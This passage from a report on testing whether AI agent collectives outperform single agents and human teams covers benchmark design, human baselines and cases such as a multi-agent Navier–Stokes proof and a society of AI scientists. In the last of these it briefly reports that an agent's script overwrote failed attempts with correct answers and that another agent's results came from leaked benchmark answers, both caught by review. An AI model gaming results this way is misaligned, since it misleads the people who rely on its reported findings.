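This also avoids a problem with comparing gains in percentage points. Suppose an organisation adds 1 to b. This raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% on a task of medium difficulty, but only from 88% to 95% on an easy one. A group of strong agents would seem to gain less from the same organisation because it has fewer errors left to correct. If a tester compared gains in percentage points across many models, those with high scores would show small gains everywhere, and this alone could produce a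 factor.

The simple sum assumes that an organisation helps every model equally. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested eight language models on 25 tasks in a simulated wildfire and found some support for this. A method of organising teams into hierarchies improved performance by broadly similar percentages across the models. Larger models did not always form better teams.

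Kim and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since a hybrid group did better than a single agent with both Gemini models but worse with GPT-5.2. Eight models are also too few to rule out moderate differences between them. The wildfire tasks are much more like each other than like proving theorems, for example, so they can't show whether the hierarchies would help with other kinds of work.

### Testing whether an advantage is general

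To assess a claim about collective superintelligence, it is most useful to check whether an organisation's advantage on some tasks predicts its advantage on others. This is different from checking whether the advantage is general, as the example below shows. It gives two organisations' interaction gains on three tasks, in percentage points.

| Case | Organisation A | Organisation B | Same ranking on every task? | Gain on every task? |
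|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help equally | +10, +10, +10 | +10, +10, +10 | No, they tie | Yes |
| Both do harm, B more | −5, −5, −5 | −15, −15, −15 | Yes | No |
| Both help, A more | +20, +20, +20 | +10, +10, +10 | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, interaction helps on every kind of task, but there are no differences for a factor to explain. In the second, the factor would rank A first even though its agents would do better working separately. A tester who wants to know whether an advantage is general should therefore report the gain on each kind of task, and use a factor only to check whether organisations rank similarly across tasks.

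The gains so far depend heavily on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews the evidence and describes the results of teams against single agents as mixed. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that extra agents hardly helped when language models made rough numerical estimates. Averaging the estimates reduced the error by only about 6%, because averaging cancels individual errors and about 87% of the squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was a bias that the estimates shared. An organisation that collects several answers and picks the best could do well on puzzles and still gain almost nothing on estimates like these.

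The best part of Woolley's design to copy is holding back a criterion task. A tester could organise the same copies in thirty different ways, rank these organisations on puzzles, document research and coding at the same token budget, then see whether the ranking predicts their results on negotiation or planning experiments. The held-back tasks should differ in kind from the others, because predicting one coding test from another would show little about whether the ability is general.

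The result would be useful in safety testing. A laboratory can't try every organisation on every dangerous task, and some are too risky or expensive to run often. If rankings carry over well from task to task, the laboratory could search for the best organisation on cheap, harmless tasks and try only the leading few on the dangerous ones. If they carry over as weakly as c does among people, with a correlation of about 0.26, the best organisation on the harmless tasks will often not be the best on a given dangerous task, and the laboratory will need a separate search for each dangerous task.

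## Comparing a collective with human experts, teams and institutions

A collective can beat the same copies working separately on every kind of task and still do worse than people. To show whether it is superhuman, a tester needs to specify which person, team or institution it has to beat, and the time, tools and money available to them.

### A ladder of human yardsticks

The table lists five yardsticks in rising order, with medicine as the example.

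| Yardstick | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | An adult with no medical training | Give many people the same cases |
| Best expert | A leading specialist in the disease | Give the cases to several specialists |
| Expert team | Specialists who discuss each case | Give the cases to several teams |
| Large institution | A teaching hospital with laboratories and records | Compare results on real patients |
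| Research field | Everything that medical researchers find out in decades | Use the historical record |

Beating one person is weak evidence about the lower rows, because groups of people already outperform individuals on many tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than anyone who works there. It also lists seven studies, most of which found that groups did better than individuals. In Gurnee's 1936 experiment, groups learned mazes faster than individuals and made fewer wrong moves. In Gordon's 1924 study, averages of several people's weight estimates were more accurate than single estimates, and accuracy increased with group size.

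The survey also lists exceptions. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of the game of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

Most of these studies compared a group with one person, which is a poor way to find out whether discussion helps. But why the group did better doesn't matter when choosing a human baseline. Even if five engineers outperform one only because they make five attempts, a company can hire all five, so a collective meant to surpass human engineering has to beat all five.

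Larger groups don't outperform smaller ones on every task. One commenter on the AI Impacts page notes that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or gives up some other mistake that investors had recognised for years. A large institution can therefore do worse than a few well-informed outsiders, and a collective that outperforms the institution may not outperform those outsiders. Another commenter suggests that AI would have to outpace all of human science, perhaps by 10 to 100 times, to really affect human life.

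### What people need for a fair contest

The choice of experts can determine whether a collective appears to outperform them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human scores on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. People who had or were studying for PhDs in other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Specialists scored 81% in one study and 70% in another. A collective that scored 75% would beat the non-specialists and one group of specialists, but not the other.

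The number of experts also affects how precise the comparison is. In *AgentClinic*, a test of simulated medical consultations, three physicians averaged 54%, with a margin of 28.5 points either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62% and GPT-4's 52% both fall within that margin, so the study can't show whether either model was better or worse than doctors.

People also need an incentive because, unlike an agent, a tired volunteer works less carefully on the fortieth problem than on the first. It is sensible to pay experts their normal rate, plus a bonus for correct answers rather than speed.

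A human team needs time to learn to work together. AI Impacts cites a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues in which groups with a shared history were better at detecting lies than newly formed groups. Earlier research found that newly formed groups did no better than individuals. If a tester spends weeks looking for the best way to organise the copies but compares them with a team of people who have just met, the comparison will understate what human teams can do.

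The hardest choice is whether to let the people use AI. Most professionals now can, so banning it makes the comparison artificial. But if they rely on the same model as the collective, the comparison no longer measures human ability. A tester with enough money should run it both ways, once with people who can't use AI, to find out whether the collective is superhuman, and once with people who can, to find out whether replacing them with a collective would improve the results.

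### How the matching rule can reverse a verdict

A tester also has to decide whether to give both sides the same time, the same money, or whatever each would normally use. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT that shows how much this choice can matter. About forty outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medalists.

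OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark, scored 22% and beat the average team. But at least one team got the right answer on 35% of the questions. The table shows how whether the model beats the humans depends on the way the teams' scores are combined.

| Human score | AI score | Human hours per question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | One run | About 1 | AI ahead |
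| Any of eight teams | One run | About 8 | People ahead |
| Any of eight teams | Any of eight runs | About 8 | Unknown |
| Any of eight teams | As many runs as the people's pay would buy | About 8 | Unknown |

The second row compares eight attempts by people with one by the model. People solved about eight of the 23 questions and o4-mini about five, so seven more runs of o4-mini would have needed to add only three questions to match the human score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports how many questions a later model, GPT-5, solved at least once in 32 runs.

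Giving both sides the same budget would favour the model further. At $100 an hour, forty people cost $18,000 for the afternoon. If one run on all the questions costs $20, the same budget would cover 900 runs. Removing the time limit would favour the people, because an hour per question is very little for problems that often take experts several hours of joint work.

Each rule suits a different purpose. A company deciding whom to hire cares about cost, while a government facing an epidemic cares about speed. A test of the claim that AI can do what humanity can't should give the people as much time as they can use. As with growth curves, a tester who records scores, time and costs throughout a contest can apply all these rules to it.

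The competition illustrates the rules better than it measures human ability. According to Digital Applied (2026), an Epoch AI audit found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems. At that rate, about ten of the competition's 23 questions would have been faulty, while the gap between the teams and the model was three questions. Models have also improved since then. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath.

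### Microsoft's panel against individual doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO, has a much larger lead over people. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

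*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that isn't in the file, the model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result can't serve as a clue. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would be largely the same.

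MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's reasoning for consistency. They debate, then agree to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

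In one case, a hospital patient in alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

Across all the cases, though, the panel added little accuracy. In the 2025 results, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time and the panel 81.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doctors without references averaged 20%, so nearly all of the system's lead over them came from the underlying model. The panel more clearly reduced the average cost of tests, from $7,850 to $4,735. Running several panels and having another choose among their diagnoses raised accuracy to 85.5%, a reliable improvement over one run of o3. That comparison doesn't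 show whether debate helped more than extra attempts would have.

The human baseline was weak. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist doctors with a median of 12 years' experience and asked each to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case and couldn't look anything up or consult a colleague. The best of them scored 41%, twice the average. The ban on searching was reasonable because the cases are online, but the *Science* results suggest that it lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points. Generalists would also normally refer such patients to specialists, who did not take part in either study. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should compete with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams.

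The averages give a rough limit on what several generalists could have achieved by working separately. If each doctor is right 20% of the time and all cases are equally hard, at least one of five doctors is right on

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

of cases. Real cases vary in difficulty, which makes the true figure lower. Five generalists without references would therefore have lost to MAI-DxO even if someone had always picked the best of their five answers. With references, each is right 36% of the time and the limit becomes 1 − 0.64⁵ = 89%, which is above the system's 83%. The published averages therefore can't rule out that five generalists with textbooks would match it, and specialists might do better still.

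Microsoft could reduce this uncertainty with existing data from its 2025 study, which collected 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case. That is enough to count how often at least one doctor in a group of five was right, and how often the group's most common diagnosis was right. Measuring what specialists achieve by discussing cases with each other would require a new experiment.

Few studies have compared an AI collective directly with human teams. The MIT competition compared human teams with a single model, and Microsoft compared an AI panel with individual doctors. The clearest direct comparison is still in HiddenBench, where human groups beat GPT-4.1 groups, but it covered only three tasks and GPT-4.1 is now old.

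### Putting people and AI on one scale

Running every collective against every kind of human team would be expensive. Item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who took different exams, offers a way to combine results from separate tests. It gives every test taker an ability and every test a difficulty on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI models with the equation

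score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on one benchmark and model B scores 50% on another. If a third model scores 90% on A's benchmark and 20% on B's, then B's benchmark is harder and B must be more capable. Ho and colleagues used this method to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, although they had only about a fifth of the possible scores. Epoch AI uses the same method to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks.

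Like the c factor, this scale only ranks test takers against each other, so it can't show that a system is superhuman unless it is linked to human performance. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) anchors difficulty to the time people take to complete a task. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead included groups of people among the test takers, as if they were AI models.

| Test taker | Estimated capability |
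|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The lab concluded that leading models were almost level with teams of professionals on well-defined technical tasks, but there is too little human data to support this. The committee's position depends on only two numbers. The first is the 35% from the MIT competition, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight separate teams solved it. The second is a 79.6% rate of agreement between finance experts, which doesn't measure teamwork. The "top performer" combines one mathematics olympiad champion with the top player on GeoBench, a test that involves images.

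*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the lab's follow-up, has more data and more cautious statistics. But it assumes that experts working as a committee never do worse on any skill than one of them would alone. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, since test takers had results on only 6% of the benchmarks, though it means the scale can't show when teamwork hurts human performance, as it often does in brainstorming.

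### Whether collectives belong on the same scale

A single capability scale works only if the same tests are hard for everyone. People solve some visual puzzles almost perfectly and guess on graduate-level chemistry, while many models do the opposite. When the lab included puzzles that are easy for people, the average human ranked above the domain experts, mainly because ordinary people had taken the puzzles and experts had taken the chemistry. The first version left out eight such benchmarks. The follow-up used four capabilities instead of one, and the results differed for each. By late summer 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge, but experts still led on abstract puzzles. Even these results are uncertain, because the human groups' positions changed in four of the ten statistical runs.

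A single scale would probably misrepresent collectives in a similar way. A collective that divides up the reading does far better than one agent on a large document search, but the groups in Kim and colleagues' study did far worse than one agent in Minecraft. A single score would underestimate the collective on document search and overestimate it in Minecraft.

A tester can check how serious this is. They would treat each combination of model, organisation and token budget as a separate test taker, much as the four-axis study does with one model at different levels of thinking effort. They would estimate each task's difficulty from single agents' results, then see where the collective's scores differ from the predictions. Ho and colleagues found such differences between companies, with Claude models doing better than predicted on software repair and worse on GeoBench. If collectives differ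 from the predictions mainly on tasks that agents can divide, the scale needs a separate dimension for divisible tasks. Human teams would also have to take the same tests, which hardly any have done.

### What saturated benchmarks hide

A benchmark is saturated when the best test takers score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose a human team has a capability of 4 and a collective has 6. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, they score 98.2% and 99.8%, so they look almost equal. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5 and the same slope, they score 27% and 73%.

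Making an easy benchmark more precise can take many extra questions. In this kind of model, the information one question gives about capability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. At 98%, a test needs about 13 times as many questions as at 50% to be equally precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is precise over a narrow range of ability, while one with a wide spread of difficulties covers more of the range but has few questions at each level. To compare a collective with an expert team, the tester should mostly use questions that both are expected to answer correctly about 20% to 80% of the time.

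Saturation can also make humans appear to be ahead when they are not. People are still ahead on the four-axis study's scale for older question-answering tests, but the eight benchmarks that define this scale were nearly saturated by mid-2024, and nobody ran them on leading models after that. Errors in the official answers have a similar effect. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, even a perfect collective will score about 95%, and on a scale that assumes a maximum of 100%, the errors will look like difficult questions.

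Benchmarks that are too hard cause the opposite problem. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, a scale can't distinguish a test that is slightly too hard from one that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Problems that no human has solved

Open research problems have no ceiling of this kind, and AI agents have already solved some of them. A solution shows that the system did something people had not yet done, but not how much better than people it is, because nobody knows how likely people were to succeed. The only available guide is how much effort people had already made, which may be a century of work by hundreds of specialists or a little part-time work by two people.

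A long history of failed attempts doesn't prove that human experts can't solve a problem. If 60 independent attempts have failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 5%, because at that rate all 60 would fail about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real attempts are less informative because researchers in the same field tend to try similar ideas. A tester should therefore report how many people worked on the problem, for how long and how recently, and whether their tools were as good as the collective's.

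Open problems are also a biased sample because they are the ones people haven't solved. A collective that resolves a famous conjecture might still fail on many problems that specialists solve routinely. A fairer contest would fix a list of, say, 30 open problems in advance and give expert teams and the collective the same year to work on it. If the experts solved none and the collective solved six, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The experts would need to work on the list full time, which makes this one of the most expensive human baselines to measure.

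## What large agent populations have shown so far

In September 2026, a collective of AI agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Other large groups of agents have searched for enzymes, run a scientific journal, and used a social network, where they mostly ignored each other. Many of these groups are far bigger than those in most controlled experiments, but few of the projects included a comparison that could show what the agents gained from working together.

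### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's agents proved that the flow doesn't always stay smooth, because a smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest speed up without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

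On 1 September, a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems prompted OpenAI's researchers to set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. The agents ran a new model that the researchers had just begun training and describe as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on public sale. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

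The agents first solved one of the easier problems, which asks the same question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. This took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. During the run, it switched them to a newer version of the model and used its coding tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful findings with the other groups. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

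The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. Each of the 10,000 agents therefore averaged 13 million tokens and 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a combined 100 years or so. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

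The collective did something that mathematicians had not done in about 90 years, but it is unclear whether this required a collective. OpenAI doesn't report what one agent, or a hundred, achieved on Navier–Stokes with the same model, or how far 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra would have got. The published figures are consistent with the success coming mainly from the better model, the number of attempts or the exchange of findings. The Euler run comes closest to testing a smaller group, but it was on a different problem.

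The best sign that interaction mattered is that the successful group had received findings from other groups. But the group might have succeeded without those findings, and one agent with the same notes might have used them as well as 10,000 agents did.

### Whose ideas were they?

The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the method they were using on the full problem.

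Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said that the model had solved the Euler problem independently, by a totally different method. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it recognises that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the pair's ideas influenced the Navier–Stokes proof.

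A hint from outside can replace a great deal of searching. If only one of a hundred plausible approaches to a problem works, a group that knows which one can skip 99% of the search, and an observer who doesn't know about the hint will credit the group with the whole search. Even a rumour that someone has succeeded is useful, since it suggests that the problem is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. According to OpenAI, a rumour prompted the whole effort, though the agents' own Euler proof made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target.

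How much a hint matters depends on the claim being tested. If the agents used an idea that people had developed, the proof is weaker evidence that the agents outperform people, because people did some of the work. A test for an interaction gain is still valid with hints, as long as the agents working separately get the same ones.

The same dispute arose over a discovery in biology. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search a huge DNA database. In 21 hours, the agents found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knew what it did. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with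 only high-level direction from our scientists."

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a Copenhagen biologist, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months*, 2026). The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic answered that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He suggests instead that people probably guided the search more than Anthropic implied (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

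"High-level direction" could cover very different amounts of help. If scientists told the agents to look for one type of enzyme next to repeated DNA, the scientists had already done much of the thinking, but if they asked for anything unusual, the agents had to work out what was worth noticing. Publishing the prompts would largely clarify how much help the agents received.

If the agents did find the system without help, their success is good evidence of ability, even though a human team found it first. But the agents' 21 hours can't be compared with the team's four years, because the agents only had to notice the enzymes, while the team was studying them in depth. The case is also weak evidence that interaction between the agents helped. A database is easy to divide, so 950 agents that never exchanged a message might have found the same pattern. Nobody seems to have published a comparison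 with agents that worked separately.

### Swarms against isolated agents

A smaller physics project did include a comparison. Some thin materials can hold unusual electron states that might be useful for quantum computers, but the energy gap protecting these states is often so small that they survive only near absolute zero. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for theoretical designs with a larger gap by adjusting up to 756 numbers. A program checked each design and rejected any that lost the desired state.

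The swarms had up to 48 agents running Claude Opus 5.5, which shared ideas and results on a message board and had no coordinator. Isolated agents had the same task and tools. The table shows the ratio of the new gap to the original gap, using each design's worst result across the checks.

| Starting design | Best swarm | Six isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.8 times | 1.1 to 3.2 times |
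| Second | 16.3 times | 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 times; three found no valid design |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger token budget can't explain the difference, because each agent in a swarm used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. But a swarm can still use far more tokens in total, enough to run many isolated agents. For the first design, the gap between 3.2 and 10.8 is so wide that extra isolated attempts probably wouldn't close it. For the second, the best of only six isolated agents reached 11.5, so a few dozen more might have come close to 16.3.

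An 18-agent swarm tried 38 search strategies in its first two hours, while two isolated agents tried six between them. That is about two strategies per swarm agent and three per isolated agent, so the extra variety came from having more agents.

The record of how that swarm found its best design is more convincing. One agent enlarged the gap 1.3 times and another raised this to 2.4. A third combined findings from six agents to reach 2.9, then pushed the result to 8.1 and finally 10.56. The large gains required adjusting both the amplitude and the phase of the electrons' wavefunctions, and different agents had found the useful adjustments to each. In the swarm, 45% of the designs submitted for checking changed both, compared with fewer than 1% from isolated agents. Interaction could plausibly help by letting agents combine such findings. An easy control would be to tell isolated agents to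 vary both at once, which could weaken the result.

*SwarmWorld*, an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, used a stronger baseline. Hundreds of initially identical agents built devices in a simulated world and wrote programs to control them (Envisioning, 2026). The experimenters then removed the agents and tested whether the devices kept working under disturbances the agents had never seen. Nobody assigned roles, but some agents became explorers and others builders or caretakers. Most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device, rather than through messages.

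The interacting societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technology than the best of many isolated searches, but isolated search remained competitive for the single strongest device. Downes (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the experiments support "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when agents must build and maintain many interdependent technologies. To check the advantage in breadth, a tester should pool what all the isolated agents built, as in the brainstorming experiments.

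The two studies seem to disagree. The physics swarm had an advantage in searching for a single record-setting object, the kind of task where *SwarmWorld* found little advantage. The unequal budgets may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the best physics design combined pieces that different agents had found, while a single agent in *SwarmWorld* could apparently make an excellent device without help. Navier–Stokes also called for a single object, a proof, so the agents may not have needed to work together to find it.

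### A society of AI scientists

Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues studied a whole research community of AI agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* (summarised in Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People chose the topics and supplied the hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

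The agents were good at checking numbers, and they reproduced every headline finding they recomputed from the saved output files. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. While its referees were offline, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning led another agent to check its own submission and find that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% without the leak, and the agent withdrew the paper.

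Referees that read only the text did much worse. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so an objection was almost no evidence that the flaw was still there. A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The lesson for testers is to give agents that check each other's work the means to run it.

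The agents were weaker at interpretation and new ideas. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. The table compares 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers, all on continual learning, or how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
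| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

This exaggerates the difference, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty and strong results. A second comparison used 202 human preprints that had not been through this selection. Two AI judges rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour and only 0.39 points lower for novelty. But the judges read only the text, and all 21 text-only judge configurations the researchers checked had failed a basic test with scrambled words. The true gap in novelty could therefore be larger or smaller than in either comparison.

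The study offers little evidence that the community achieved more than its members would have separately. Citation chains were no longer than chance would produce, so agents rarely built long lines of work on each other's findings. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, much like the agents in Lazer and Friedman's fast networks. Agents checking each other's work is a better candidate for an interaction gain, since the editor's warning led another agent to find an error it had missed. A tester would still have to compare this checking with the results of agents that use the same number of tokens to recheck their own code.

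### Two million agents that rarely reply

MoltBook is a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. Li and colleagues used it to test whether collective intelligence appears by itself in a large enough population. They added their own "probing agents", which posed as ordinary members. Each one posted a problem with a known answer and then took no further part in the discussion.

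The Superminds Test has three tiers. The top tier uses very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The middle tier uses school maths problems in which several probing agents each supply one of the necessary facts in a comment. In the bottom tier, members only have to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number. If a society fails at the top tier, the lower tiers help show why.

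| Tier | Posts | Posts without a reply | When members did reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | A right answer to 4 of 35 questions |
| Combining facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued the count |

For 0.19% of the hard questions, at least one comment contained the right answer, and for 0.14%, the discussion as a whole reached it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many members run on, scored 7.0% and 15.7% alone. Nearly all of that gap arose because most questions received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the society got four right while the two models got five and seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

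Li and colleagues also gave the comments to nine models as extra reading, after removing any explicit answers. Three models did better with them, five did worse and one stayed the same. No model's score changed by more than four questions out of 35, so the comments had no clear effect. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not enough for collective intelligence, and their evidence is strong. But MoltBook is weak evidence of what a purpose-built collective could do, because its agents have different owners and often run on different models. Nobody gave them a common goal, required them to read anything or asked them for a joint answer. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, all worked on one question and had each sent about 270 messages by the end.

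The tiers would also be useful for testing purpose-built collectives. Counting tasks cost almost nothing to run, and agents that can't continue a sequence as a group are probably not reading each other's messages. A tester who finds this out early can fix how the group is organised before paying for a harder test.

### What one achievement can prove

The table applies the three claims from the start to all six cases.

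| Case | Beats the human yardstick | Beats one copy | Interaction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Yes, on one problem | Not reported | Not reported |
| Enzyme search | Disputed | No known test | No known test |
| Physics search | Yes, beats earlier designs | Yes | Likely, but budgets were unequal |
| Society of AI scientists | More rigorous, less original | No known test | No known test |
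| MoltBook | Not tested | No | No |
| *SwarmWorld* | Not tested | Yes, for range of technology | Yes for range, unclear for the best device |

A single achievement can prove that a system reached a certain level of capability. Lean accepted the Navier–Stokes proof, so a system with that model, that budget and whatever outside help it had can solve a problem of that difficulty. This is true regardless of who deserves the credit, and it may be the most important fact for anyone worried about what such systems could do.

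One agent's repeated failure, followed by success with 10,000 agents, doesn't prove that interaction was the cause. Suppose each agent working alone had a 1 in 14,000 chance of finding the proof. A laboratory that tried one agent a hundred times would almost certainly see it fail every time, but 10,000 separate agents would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. The same results could therefore occur even if the messages contributed nothing. It is also possible that no single agent could ever have finished the proof. Only a run with many agents working separately could distinguish these cases.

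Repeating the Navier–Stokes run would cost millions of dollars each time, but repeating the Euler run would be much cheaper. The Euler run used nearly 100 agents for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the maximum possible in the Navier–Stokes run. If the agents wrote at the same rate in both runs, each Euler run would cost roughly $40,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. OpenAI could run ten groups of agents that communicate and ten that don't for under $1 million. It would have to use the early September version of the model and the same stored copy of the internet, because newer models may have been trained on the solution.

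One achievement also cannot prove that an ability is general. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one. Its agents' failure to solve the others is weak evidence of a limit, since OpenAI moved them to Navier–Stokes before the other attempts were finished. But their success on one problem is also weak evidence about the rest. Unless a laboratory publishes its failures, outsiders cannot tell whether the problem it solved was the only one it attempted or one of fifty.

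## How large and how varied a test must be

Ten Euler runs with messages and ten without, as suggested above, could detect only a very large effect. If one of the ten runs without messages produced the proof, seven of the ten with messages would have to produce it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers usually report gains of a few percentage points on ordinary benchmarks, and detecting gains that small takes hundreds of tasks.

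### Why scores vary

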